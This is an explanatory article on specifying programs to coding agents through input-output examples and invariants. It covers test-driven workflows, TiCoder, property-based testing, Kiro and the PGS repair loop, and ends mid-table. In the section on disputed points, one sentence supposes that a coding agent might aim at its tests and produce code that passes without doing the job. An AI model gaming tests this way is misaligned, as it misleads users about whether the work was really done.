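# Specifying program properties to coding agents: invariants and input-output examples

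## What it means to specify a program to a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a program's files, runs commands, and repeats these steps until it judges a programming task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The person who sets the task may write none of the code, so their main work is saying what the program should do. A specification is any statement of what a program should do. It can consist of sample inputs with their correct outputs, general statements that must be true on every run, or both, usually along with some ordinary English.

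*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines the "intent gap" as the difference between what a user means and what a program does. The gap is as old as programming, but Lahiri argues that agents widen it because they produce code faster than people can review it, and the code tends to look right even when it is wrong.

### From request to code

An agent turns a request into code by working in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the software around the model puts the user's message into a longer prompt and sends it to the model. The model's response may call for a tool, for example to open a file, replace some lines or run the tests. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which responds again. The turn ends when the model produces a message to the user. OpenAI notes that the main output is often the edited code on the user's machine, and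 that the message does little more than signal that the work is over.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same loop as three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Running tests is one way to verify results. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. To judge whether the task is complete, Claude has only the user's specification, the codebase and its own training.

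A constraint on the program can go in the task prompt, a context file or an executable check. The task prompt is what the user types for one job, such as "write a function that removes duplicates from a list". A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds standing instructions for every job in a project, such as "no function may alter the list it receives". ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that Codex puts the contents of AGENTS.md into the prompt above the user's message. According to the tutorial *Module 1*, Claude Code reads its CLAUDE.md files once, at the start of a conversation, so an edit made partway through has no effect until the next session. An executable check is code that runs the program, or monitors it as it runs, and then passes or fails.

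A sentence in a prompt or context file affects the program only through the model, which may follow, misread or ignore it. The result of a check doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the instructions, but it applies only to the runs that the check covers. The same guide from Anthropic advises users to make checks as quantitative as they can, because the agent can then verify more of its own work.

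### Three readings of "remove duplicates"

HumanEval, a set of Python problems that researchers use to measure how well models write code, includes a function for removing duplicates from a list. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) use this function to show how much an English description can leave open. "Removing duplicates" could mean keeping one copy of each repeated value or removing every copy. The programmer in their example wants every copy removed, but the typical model answer that Lahiri shows for the same request keeps one.

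Another reasonable programmer might expect the result in sorted order. On the list [3, 1, 3, 2] the three readings give three different answers.

| Reading | Input-output example | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Keep first occurrences, in order | [3, 1, 3, 2] → [3, 1, 2] | The output contains every value of the input exactly once and nothing else, in the order in which the values first occur in the input |
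| Return the distinct values, sorted | [3, 1, 3, 2] → [1, 2, 3] | The output contains every value of the input and nothing else, and each item is greater than the one before it |
| Keep only the values that occur once | [3, 1, 3, 2] → [1, 2] | The output contains, exactly once and in input order, each value that occurs exactly once in the input, and nothing else |

Whether an example can distinguish two readings depends on its input. Endres and colleagues and Lahiri both use the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], for which the first two readings return [1, 2, 3, 4], so no example with that input can distinguish them. An example with the list [3, 1, 3, 2] can, but the output in the last row, [1, 2], is both sorted and in input order, so it doesn't show which order is intended.

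An input-output example, as in the middle column, is one input with the output that the program must give for it. When a machine runs it automatically, it is a test. In Python, where `assert` stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false, a test for the first reading takes one line:

```
assert remove_duplicates([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]
```

An invariant is a statement that must hold on every run or in every state. Textbooks often reserve the word for something that stays true while a loop repeats or an object exists. The broader sense that suits coding agents also includes security rules ("no user can read another user's messages") and a function's preconditions and postconditions. A postcondition is an invariant about a function's output, stated in relation to its input, as in the right-hand column. A precondition is what must be true beforehand for the postcondition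 to apply. The sorted reading needs a precondition, such as that every item is a number, because a list that mixes numbers with words has no obvious order.

Lahiri writes the postcondition for the last reading as two assertions. Spelled out as loops, with `given` for the input list and `output` for the result, they come to this:

```
for item in output:
    assert given.count(item) == 1

for item in given:
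    if given.count(item) == 1:
        assert item in output
```

In words, an item is in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. These lines don't mention a particular list, so they apply to any list. How much assurance they give depends on how someone checks them, which is why Lahiri separates specification (what the code should do) from verification (checking that the code does it). A test run covers finitely many inputs, which a tool can generate automatically (property-based testing). A runtime check left in the finished program covers each execution, but only a proof covers all possible inputs.

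### Specifications as sets of programs

Examples and invariants both divide the possible programs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so one can treat a specification as the set, *A*, of programs that it accepts. The one-line test above accepts every program that returns [3, 1, 2] for [3, 1, 3, 2], whatever the program does with other lists. A precondition *P* with a postcondition *R* accepts every program *p* for which *R*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) holds on all inputs *x* that satisfy *P*. When a user gives several statements, *A* contains only the programs that satisfy all of them, so adding a statement can shrink *A* but never enlarge it.

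A specification under-determines a program when several programs with different behaviour satisfy it. A program that deletes the third item of any list also turns [3, 1, 3, 2] into [3, 1, 2]. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives a more extreme example, factorial(6) = 720. An enormous number of functions fit it, including one that returns 720 for every input.

Postconditions can leave just as much undecided, as the published ones for removing duplicates do. Endres and colleagues print the first of Lahiri's two assertions on its own, as the condition that matches the programmer's intent. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no item that could break the rule. Their condition for the reading that keeps one copy compares only the number of distinct values before and after, so a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies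 it. Lahiri's second assertion rules out the empty list if any value occurs exactly once in the input. But for [3, 1, 3, 2], the two assertions together still accept both [2, 1] and [1, 1, 2], because neither checks the order of the result or how many copies of a value it contains.

Judging a specification requires a second set, *W*, of the programs that the user would accept. In Lahiri's terms, a specification is sound if it accepts every correct program (*W* ⊆ *A*) and complete if it rejects every incorrect one (*A* ⊆ *W*). Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Endres and colleagues point out that the assertion `true` holds for any program, so it never rejects a correct program or an incorrect one. Over-specification is the opposite problem, in which the specification rejects some programs that the user would have accepted.

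Suppose that a user wants each value once and does not care about the order. The postcondition "the output contains every value of the input exactly once, and nothing else" is then both sound and complete, even though it leaves the order undecided. Under-determination is harmful only if the specification accepts a wrong program. The example [3, 1, 3, 2] → [3, 1, 2] is both too strict and too loose for this user, because it rejects a correct program that sorts the distinct values and accepts an incorrect one that always deletes the third item.

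Nobody can write *W* down in full before the work starts. Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so researchers who measure soundness and completeness have to substitute something for the user's judgment, such as a reference solution or a set of tests.

### Where the two styles come from

The habit of stating general conditions comes from the study of program proofs. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces it to three articles, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart, which had to be true whenever the program passed along that connection. If each command leads from a true proposition to a true proposition, the proposition at the exit is true whenever the program gets there. Hoare's *An Axiomatic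 Basis for Computer Programming* applied the method to program text and introduced the notation *P*{*Q*}*R*, which means that if *P* is true before program *Q* starts, *R* will be true when it completes. Hoare's worked example divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. Its postcondition is that *x* equals the remainder plus *y* times the quotient, and the remainder is smaller than *y*. The notation doesn't mean that the program will complete. If *y* = 0, the subtraction goes on forever and the statement still counts as true. Hoare contrasted proofs with the usual practice of the time, which was to try a fair variety of cases and then believe that the program would always work.

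Synthesis from examples, in which a machine writes a program to fit given cases, developed in the 1970s around LISP, a list-processing language. Hardy (1975), *Synthesis of LISP Functions from Examples*, described a system that inferred the "obviously" intended function (Hardy's quotation marks) from a single input and its output. THESYS, the system in Summers (1977), *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples*, was more systematic. It derived the computation behind each example, then the conditions that determine which step to take, and then recurrence relations, from which it built a recursive program.

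The method reached ordinary office workers through spreadsheets. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied help forums and found that users most often specified what they wanted by example, and that arriving at the right program could take several rounds over several days. In one thread, a user wanted to extract telephone numbers from longer strings. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after a closing bracket, but failed on a row with no bracket. The second looked for the first hyphen, but failed on a hyphenated name. The third looked for the pattern ???-???-????, which satisfied the user. Gulwani's synthesiser replaced the expert and typically needed one to four rounds. FlashFill, an Excel feature, is based on this work, and Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Programming*, count it among the most popular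 real-world applications of program synthesis.

### The question and the points in dispute

A coding agent accepts examples, invariants and plain English in the same message. It handles gaps in the specification differently from older tools such as Gulwani's system, which searched a small, purpose-built language and ranked the programs that fit. An agent writes in general-purpose languages and fills the gaps with what its training makes likely, which may not be what the user intended. The user has to decide whether to give it examples, invariants or both, and for which parts of the job.

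Examples are easier to write than invariants. Lyu and colleagues observe that software engineers are reluctant to write formal specifications, while Gulwani's forum users wrote examples without being taught to. But a one-line invariant can cover inputs that nobody thought to list. Which advantage matters more depends largely on facts about agents and the people who use them. Examples are less useful if many wrong programs satisfy a sensible handful of them, or if an agent that can run the tests aims at them and often produces code that passes without doing the job. An invariant in a prompt or a context file is of little use if the agent drops it halfway through a long task, and security instructions are useful only if they make the code safer. The invariant must also be correct, and the published postconditions for removing duplicates suggest that this is hard even for specialists working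 on a one-line function.

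## The case for specifying by input-output examples

Advocates of examples argue that people often know what they want in a particular case before they can state the general rule, and that a particular case takes little time to write. A user who wants duplicates removed from a list may be unable to write a correct postcondition, but can look at [3, 1, 3, 2] and write down the answer they want. A colleague who has never programmed can check that answer.

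Examples also help at boundaries, where English is often vague. In *Use tests as feedback*, Copes considers a rule that display names must have 1 to 50 characters. Names of 1 and 50 characters should succeed, while an empty name and a name of 51 characters should fail. Copes argues that such cases define the boundary more clearly than the instruction "validate the display name". That instruction doesn't mention length, but even "between 1 and 50 characters" can leave a reader unsure whether 50 is allowed, and the 50-character example settles this. *Best Practices for Claude Code* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's advice to users, similarly recommends replacing "implement a function that validates email addresses" with a request that lists user@example.com as true and "invalid" as false.

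An agent can also run the examples to check its code while it works. Without such a check, the user has to notice every mistake, according to Anthropic's *best practices*. The user can ask Claude in the prompt to keep revising the code until the check passes, or install a script that stops Claude from ending its turn while the check fails. Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks. OpenAI's *Best practices* advises users to include a "Done when" condition in the prompt, such as tests passing. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that Codex produces better output when it can verify its work.

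### Writing the tests first

In test-driven development, programmers write automated tests for every piece of code, and in the strictest form they write the tests first. In *Red/green TDD* (February 2026), the programmer Simon Willison called this test-first form "a fantastic fit for coding agents" because it guards against code that doesn't work and code that nobody needs. The agent writes the tests, confirms that they fail (red), then works on the code until they pass (green).

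The red step catches useless tests. Suppose that `remove_duplicates` currently returns its input unchanged. The test [1, 2, 3] → [1, 2, 3] already passes, so it can't show whether the agent has added anything. The test [3, 1, 3, 2] → [3, 1, 2] fails until the function drops the second 3.

Anthropic has promoted the same routine since 2025. According to *claude code best practices*, a summary of its advice from that year, the user asks Claude to write tests from expected input-output pairs, run them, confirm that they fail, and commit them before writing any code. Committing the tests first also makes any later change to them visible. Anthropic's current guide suggests having one session write the tests and another write the code to pass them.

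Programmers used to object that tests take too long to write and have to be rewritten whenever the code changes. Willison replies that an agent can now write them in minutes, and that automated tests are "no longer optional" when working with agents. If the agent also supplies the expected outputs, those outputs are the model's guess at what the user wants, and they specify the user's intent only once the user has read and approved them. Users won't read hundreds of tests, so it matters which ones they see.

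### Finding the input that settles an ambiguity

Both companies suggest that the agent interview the user before it starts on a large or unclear task. There is a mechanical way to choose the questions:

1. Generate several candidate programs from the same request.
2. Run them on many inputs and find one on which their outputs differ.
3. Ask the user which output is right for that input.
4. Discard every candidate that gives a different output.
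5. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree on every input tried.

Suppose the request is "remove duplicates" and the model writes four programs. Three follow the readings discussed earlier, and the fourth keeps the last occurrence of each value instead of the first.

| Candidate | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | [3, 1, 3, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep first occurrences | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [3, 1, 2] |
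| Return distinct values, sorted | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] |
| Keep values that occur once | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 2] |
| Keep last occurrences | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 3, 2, 4] | [1, 3, 2] |

Asking the user about [1, 2, 3] would waste their time, because all four programs return the same list. On [3, 1, 3, 2] they return four different lists, so the right output for that input rules out all but one program. The user doesn't need to have thought about order, or about first and last occurrences, before being asked.

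Lahiri gives a similar dialogue for the request "find the shared elements from two lists". The user first approves [2, 3] as the answer for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], then rejects [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. The rejection shows that the user wants each shared value only once, which the first example could not show because neither of its input lists contains a repeat.

The procedure can only reveal ambiguities that the candidates resolve differently. If the user considers "Ana" and "ana" duplicates but all the candidates treat them as different, no input will make the candidates give different results on this point.

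### TiCoder

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, turned this procedure into a system called TiCoder. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, using the score

min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures).

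Two of the four programs above pass the test [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] → [1, 2, 3, 4] and two fail it, for a score of 1. One program passes the test [3, 1, 3, 2] → [3, 1, 2] and three fail it, for a score of 1/3. TiCoder would therefore ask the user about the first test. Either answer would eliminate two programs, and one more yes-or-no question would leave only one.

In the simpler version of TiCoder, the user only says whether a test should pass or fail. In the other version, a user who rejects a test can also supply the correct output. A single answer can then give TiCoder more information, as it did for [3, 1, 3, 2]. Both versions rank the tests in the same way.

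Users can also answer that a test is undefined, meaning that its input violates a precondition. That answer can waste a question. For one benchmark task, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed it, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The reference solution also crashed on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", and TiCoder could not discard any candidates.

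Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. (Lahiri, a co-author, later described all 15 as professional developers.) The participants worked on three short Python tasks, each with five candidate programs written by GPT-3.5, only one of them correct. They had to say which program on their screen was correct, if any. Everyone used three assistants, one per task. One assistant showed all five programs. The other two first asked the participant about two tests and removed any program that contradicted the answers.

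| Assistant | Correct judgements | Mean time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| User says pass or fail | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| User supplies the output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant (*p* = 0.001), but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Both forms of TiCoder significantly reduced the mental load that participants reported.

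The gap between 84% and 64% may arise because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the test [1, 2, 4, 6] → 0 correctly said it should pass. When the assistant hid the output and asked for it, half of the participants answered 3. This error makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues add that participants might not have noticed the mistake if the assistant had proposed 3 itself. On another task, though, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone in the pass-or-fail condition rejected them.

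This evidence is encouraging, but the study was small, with each percentage based on 15 judgements. The researchers also picked tests they knew would rule out one or two of the wrong programs, so TiCoder users had fewer programs to read as well as examples to help them think, and we can't tell how much each helped. In real use, the model might not generate such a helpful test.

A larger experiment replaced the user with each task's reference solution, which always answers correctly. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, GPT-4's first answer was right 67.1% of the time without TiCoder and 81.6% of the time after one pass-or-fail question. Putting all of the benchmark's own tests in the prompt gave 80.9%, so one example chosen to distinguish between candidate programs helped about as much as several that weren't chosen for that purpose. Fakhoury and colleagues note that these results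 are an upper bound, because real users make mistakes. They also doubt that the method would suit tests that need an elaborate setup, which are common in the codebases where agents now work.

### What a chosen example implies

The pragmatic argument for examples is that people choose them to be informative, and a reader who assumes this can infer more than the examples strictly imply. A program that deletes the third item fits [3, 1, 3, 2] → [3, 1, 2], but hardly anyone would read the example as a request for that. Someone who wanted the third item deleted would have picked a list without duplicates, such as [5, 6, 7, 8].

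*Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) applies this argument to regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings and reject others. Suppose a user gives `ab` as a string that should match. Both `a+b+` (one or more a's, then one or more b's) and `a+b+c?` (the same, with an optional c at the end) match it. Vaduguru and colleagues argue that the user probably wants the shorter pattern, because someone who wanted the longer one would probably have included a c.

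Their model of this reasoning comes from Rational Speech Acts, a theory of human communication, and has three steps. The steps are easy to follow if these are the only two patterns, both are equally likely at the start, and the user can give only `ab` or `abc` as a match.

1. A literal listener, *L*₀, treats all consistent patterns alike. Given `ab`, it assigns each pattern a probability of 1/2. Given `abc`, it is certain of `a+b+c?`.
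2. A speaker, *S*₁, chooses examples in proportion to the probability that *L*₀ would recover the intended pattern. A speaker who means `a+b+` can only say `ab`. For one who means `a+b+c?`, the weights are 1/2 for `ab` and 1 for `abc`, so this speaker says `ab` with probability 1/3.
3. A pragmatic listener, *L*₁, asks how likely each speaker was to say `ab`. The odds are 1 to 1/3, so the probability of `a+b+` is 3/4.

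The result depends on which examples the listener thinks the user could have given. If the user could also have said that `abc` must not match, a user who means `a+b+` would say `ab` only 1/3 of the time, and the two patterns would be equally likely again.

Real programming languages contain too many programs for this calculation, so Vaduguru and colleagues used it to select training data. One neural network generated examples for a pattern, another generated patterns that fit them, and they trained both networks on the example that the calculation ranked as most informative. Eleven people described 340 patterns to three synthesisers by giving up to ten examples of each, one at a time. The network trained on informative examples was 22.8 percentage points more accurate than one trained on random examples, a relative gain of 51.4%. It also matched a network fine-tuned on human-written examples.

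This supports the claim that people's choice of examples carries extra information, at least for regular expressions. It doesn't show that a general-purpose coding agent makes the same inference. The argument also depends on users choosing their examples with some care. A user who pastes in the first list they find may suggest a rule they didn't intend.

### Where examples are slow

Sometimes a user can see exactly what is wrong with a program but has to express it indirectly, through an example. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) gives the task of finding the most frequent pair of adjacent characters in a string. After three examples, the paper's synthesiser proposes a program that lists the pairs and uses `min` to return the alphabetically first one. A programmer can see that `min` has no place in the solution, but to say so by example, they have to invent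 a string whose most frequent pair is not the alphabetically first, such as "xyzzzy", for which the program should return "zz".

Even then, `min` may reappear. Examples can only distinguish between programs that behave differently on some input. If any program equivalent to the right one contains `min`, for instance in a step that takes the minimum of a one-item list, no number of examples can rule out `min`.

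Peleg and colleagues compared examples with direct feedback in a study of 32 developers. One group could give only examples, another could only mark parts of a program to keep or remove, and a third could do both. Marking parts was quicker per round, with a median of 60 seconds in a histogram-building task, against 132 seconds for examples. But the group that marked parts needed 12.1 rounds on average, while the examples group needed 2.5, and total time did not differ significantly between the groups.

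The examples group also reached a working program more often than the group that could only mark parts, in all three tasks (100% against 78%, 73% against 57%, and 90% against 87%), though with at most 11 sessions per group and task these gaps are uncertain. However, in 10 of the 11 histogram sessions, the examples group accepted a program that worked but was not the intended one, often because it contained a useless operation. One participant complained that the synthesiser "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do". A user of a coding agent can give examples and rule out `take(5)` in the same message. Developers in Peleg and colleagues' third group, who could both give examples and mark parts, mixed the two in this way, and examples typically made up about a third of their feedback.

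## The case for specifying by invariants

An example can only catch a mistake on an input that someone thought to write down. As Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a developer who doesn't think to test an edge case probably didn't consider it when writing the code either. The same applies to a model that writes both the program and its tests. The main argument for invariants is that one general statement covers these missed cases without anyone listing them.

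An invariant can also be easier to state than the right output. It is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to check that they are prime and multiply back to it. Some functions have no single right output. For example, NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, all of which must be positive. In work by Maaz and colleagues, Claude wrote a test for that rule, which showed that the function sometimes returned negative numbers. The researchers traced the error to a loss of precision in the calculation, and NumPy's maintainers merged their fix.

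A third argument is that invariants stay valid longer than examples. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests*, part of the documentation for Amazon's coding tool, describes them as more resilient when the implementation changes. This is true mainly where several outputs are acceptable. If the user doesn't care about order, for instance, rewriting `remove_duplicates` to sort its result could break an example but not the invariant. If only one output is acceptable, an example is just as resilient.

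In *Properties for the People*, Pierce (2026) proposes that people and agents communicate in executable properties rather than natural language. Pierce argues that the imprecision of natural language limits what people can express and makes it harder to refine a specification step by step.

### A bug that five examples miss

Suppose that a user wants to keep the first occurrence of each value, and an agent writes this function:

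```
def remove_duplicates(items):
    output = list(items)
    for i, item in enumerate(output):
        if item in output[:i]:
            del output[i]
    return output
```

It copies the list, goes through the copy and deletes any item that has already appeared. It gives the right answer for all five of these examples, which many programmers would consider a reasonable set:

- [] → []
- [1, 2, 3] → [1, 2, 3]
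- [5, 5] → [5]
- [3, 1, 3, 2] → [3, 1, 2]
- [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] → [1, 2, 3, 4]

The function is still wrong. When it deletes an item, the later items move one place to the left, but the loop still moves on to the next position, so it skips the item after the deleted one. If the skipped item is also a duplicate, it stays in the list. For [5, 5, 5] the function returns [5, 5].

The postcondition for this reading, given earlier, splits into three properties:

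1. No value occurs twice in the output.
2. The output contains the same values as the input.
3. The values are in the order in which they first occur in the input.

The function violates the first property on [5, 5, 5]. The user can state that property without knowing anything about loops and deletions, and without thinking of a list that contains a value three times.

Applying the function twice should also give the same result as applying it once. The faulty function violates this property too, because it turns [5, 5, 5] into [5, 5] and then into [5]. The property holds for all three readings of "remove duplicates" discussed earlier, so the user could require it before choosing between them.

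### Property-based testing

Somebody, or something, still has to come up with [5, 5, 5]. In property-based testing a tool does this. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell. The creator of Hypothesis, the best-known equivalent for Python, recalls in Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019) that it came out in 2015. The three properties above make a short Hypothesis test:

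```
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 3)))
def test_remove_duplicates(items):
    output = remove_duplicates(items)
    assert len(output) == len(set(output))
    assert set(output) == set(items)
    positions = [items.index(x) for x in output]
    assert positions == sorted(positions)
```

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes such a test as an approximation of

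∀*x* ∈ *X*: *pre*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *X* is the set of inputs, *pre* is the precondition, *f* is the program and *P* is the property. *X* is usually too large to try in full, so the tool checks a sample. A generator, in the line that starts with `@given`, produces the inputs. The tool runs the program on each one and evaluates the assertions. An input that makes an assertion fail is a counterexample.

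The first counterexample is often larger than it needs to be, so the tool shrinks it. Suppose the first failure is [2, 0, 2, 2], for which the function returns [2, 0, 2]. The tool removes the 0, and [2, 2, 2] still fails. It then tries smaller numbers and reaches [0, 0, 0]. No shorter list fails, so the programmer or agent sees this case, which makes the cause much easier to spot.

Finding the bug depends heavily on the generator. If it draws four items at random from 0 to 3, a quarter of the possible lists (64 of 256) expose the bug. If it draws them from 1 to 1000, only about five lists in a million do, because values rarely repeat. Pierce names the need for good generators as one of the method's two main challenges.

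Properties can also be hard to write, because they require abstract reasoning and don't suit every situation. But programmers may not need to invent them from scratch. Pierce reports that developers at the trading firm Jane Street mostly used a few standard kinds. One is the round trip, in which saving and then loading something must return the original. Another compares the program with a second implementation that should give the same results.

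Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, measured the benefit with mutations, small faults that a tool inserts into a program to check whether the tests fail. In an example from *Teralizer* (2025), a mutation changes the condition `x >= 0` to `x == 0` in a function that returns absolute values. The test abs(0) = 0 still passes, but positive inputs now produce negative results. Across 40 Python projects, Ravi and Coblenz found that the average property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutations as the average unit test. A property-based test runs on many inputs and a unit test usually runs on one, so this figure measures the benefit per test written, not per execution. Still, the first 20 inputs were enough to expose 76% of the mutations that the property-based tests caught.

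### Four levels of specification

Lahiri places tests and invariants on a four-level scale. Each higher level requires more from the person or model writing the specification and provides more assurance.

| Specification | How to check it | What success guarantees | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the program on chosen inputs | Right outputs for those inputs | Says nothing certain about other inputs |
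| Code contracts, such as assertions and postconditions | Evaluate them whenever the program runs | Each completed run satisfied the contract | Slows the program, and finds an error only when a run triggers it |
| Logical contracts, in languages such as Dafny, F* and Verus | Prove them with a program verifier | The contract holds for all possible inputs | Needs a richer specification and specialised tools |
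| Domain-specific languages | Generate the code from the specification | The code matches the specification by construction | Needs a complete specification in a special notation |

The assertions in the Hypothesis test could also serve as runtime checks at the end of `remove_duplicates` itself. They would catch wrong results for inputs that no test generated, but a failed check may crash the program for the user.

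A proof rules out the bug beforehand. A correct version of the function starts with an empty output and goes through the input, adding each item that isn't already in the output. The proof shows that after *k* items, the output contains each value among those items exactly once, in order of first occurrence. This statement is true at the start, when *k* = 0 and the output is empty. If the next item is already in the output, the function adds nothing and the statement remains true. If the item is new, the function adds it at the end, which is the right place because its first occurrence comes after all the others. When the loop has covered the whole input, the statement implies all three properties. A program verifier checks each of these steps mechanically, and no such proof exists for the faulty version.

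Lahiri's example of the fourth level is 3DGen, in which AI agents translate prose standards for network data formats into specifications in a specialised language. A compiler then generates parsers (programs that read the data) with a proof that they match the specifications. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats.

The higher levels take a lot of work outside such well-defined areas. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a full formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. The verified part must also exchange data with databases, caches and libraries that nobody has verified. Lahiri doesn't recommend proof for everything either. A team can start with tests where misunderstanding is likely and put in more effort where reliability matters. The levels can also support each other. For example, tests can expose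 a wrong postcondition.

### Specifications in prose

Many users of coding agents already write general requirements, but in English. Spec-driven development tools, such as GitHub's Spec Kit, build the whole process around a specification written before the code. Lahiri accepts that this makes it easier to trace code back to a requirement, but he objects that the requirements remain informal, so no tool can check the code against them.

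Amazon's Kiro turns written requirements into property-based tests. Each requirement states that when something happens, "THE System SHALL" respond in a certain way. In the documentation's example, a car sales app must show any car that any user adds to their favourites. A conventional test might try this with one user and Car #5, while the property-based test tries many combinations of users and cars. When a test fails, the user can change the code, the test or the requirement. Property-based tests are optional by default, and according to Kiro's documentation, examples may work better for requirements that involve external services.

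In *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, Amazon engineer Dakwala gives the vendor's own account of a case in which Kiro was building a chat application. The application stored users' API keys, the secret codes that give access to services such as OpenAI's, under each provider's name. One requirement became a round-trip property: for any provider name and any key, saving the key and then loading it must return the same key.

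The test was set to try 100 generated inputs, and the 75th broke the property. In that input, the provider's name was `__proto__`, which in JavaScript refers to an object's prototype, the object from which it inherits data and code. JavaScript ignored the attempt to store text there, so loading the key returned an empty object. An attacker who found a way to store something other than text might have been able to control values that the program read later. Dakwala says that the flaw was not exploitable as the code stood, but that later changes could have made it so. Kiro fixed it by storing the keys in an object with no prototype.

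The test found the bug largely because of its generator. Random letters would almost never spell `__proto__`, but the developers of fast-check, the testing library that Kiro used, had included it among strings that often cause bugs. So the test relied on their knowledge of awkward inputs as well as on a general rule. fast-check's *detect prototype pollution automatically* (2023) reports a similar result for a vulnerability in lodash, a popular JavaScript library. The property there was that merging two objects must not alter the built-in prototype, and it failed after nine tests. However, the author already knew about the vulnerability.

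Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Spec-Driven PBT*, which covers 25 applications that coding agents had built from requirements documents. They told Claude Opus 5 to write down invariants after reading only the requirements, then search the code for inputs that might break them. A comparison agent used the same model but derived its properties from the code alone.

| Source of the properties | Tests written | Candidate bugs | Bugs the other agent missed |
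|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements first, then code | 566 | 126 | 56 |
| Code only | 1,384 | 113 | 43 |

One bug was in a photo-sharing application whose requirements said that following a public account takes effect immediately. The agent tested this rule for two users with six different histories, and it failed for one of them. If a user had asked to follow a private account that then became public, a new attempt to follow it stayed pending. A programmer writing examples would probably test a new follower, but might well not think of this sequence.

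A bug in a chat application shows why an invariant's source matters. The requirements allowed members to remove others of equal rank. The code that removed members followed this rule, but the code that determined whether the app showed the "kick" button did not. Both agents noticed the contradiction, but because the comparison agent had only the code to work from, it suggested changing the removal code, which was correct.

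These bug counts need some caution because the applications came with no list of known bugs, so another Claude Opus 5 agent judged which failures were real. The researchers checked 25 of its decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. The two agents also had different prompts, so the source of the properties may not fully explain the difference in the number of tests.

### Property-Generated Solver

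Invariants can also help an agent repair its own code. A model that writes its own input-output tests must supply the right outputs, which can be as hard as solving the task, and if it misunderstands the task, its tests may be wrong too. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, call this a "cycle of self-deception". They argue that properties break the cycle because checking an answer is easier than producing one. On 100 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model generated correct solutions 63% of the time but verified correctly 87% of the time. The gap was widest on hard problems (32% against 76%).

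Their system, Property-Generated Solver (PGS), has two agents, a Generator and a Tester. It works as follows:

1. The Generator writes a program from the problem description.
2. The Tester derives five properties from the same description and turns them into executable checks. It discards any check that contradicts the examples supplied with the problem.
3. The Tester creates 64 inputs, inserts the checks into the program and runs it.
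4. If several inputs violate a property, the Tester picks the shortest, measured in tokens (the units of text that a model reads).
5. The Generator receives that input, the wrong output and the violated property, and revises the program.

The cycle stops when the program passes every check and example, or after five attempts.

He et al. tested separately whether the wording of the feedback matters. They took programs that had failed an example and described the same failure in two ways. On LiveCodeBench's hard problems, the success rate was 28.1% before any repair. It rose to 32.0% when the feedback gave the input with the expected and actual outputs, and to 36.2% when it described the failure as a violation of a property. On the easy problems, feedback based on the shortest failing input raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the longest.

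The next table gives the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench and on CodeContests, another set of contest problems. Code-T is a test-driven method in which a model writes the tests. The column after Code-T shows the best of the methods that imitate debugging.

| Benchmark | Model | No repair | Code-T | Best debugging method | PGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 64.4 | 70.8 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
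| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
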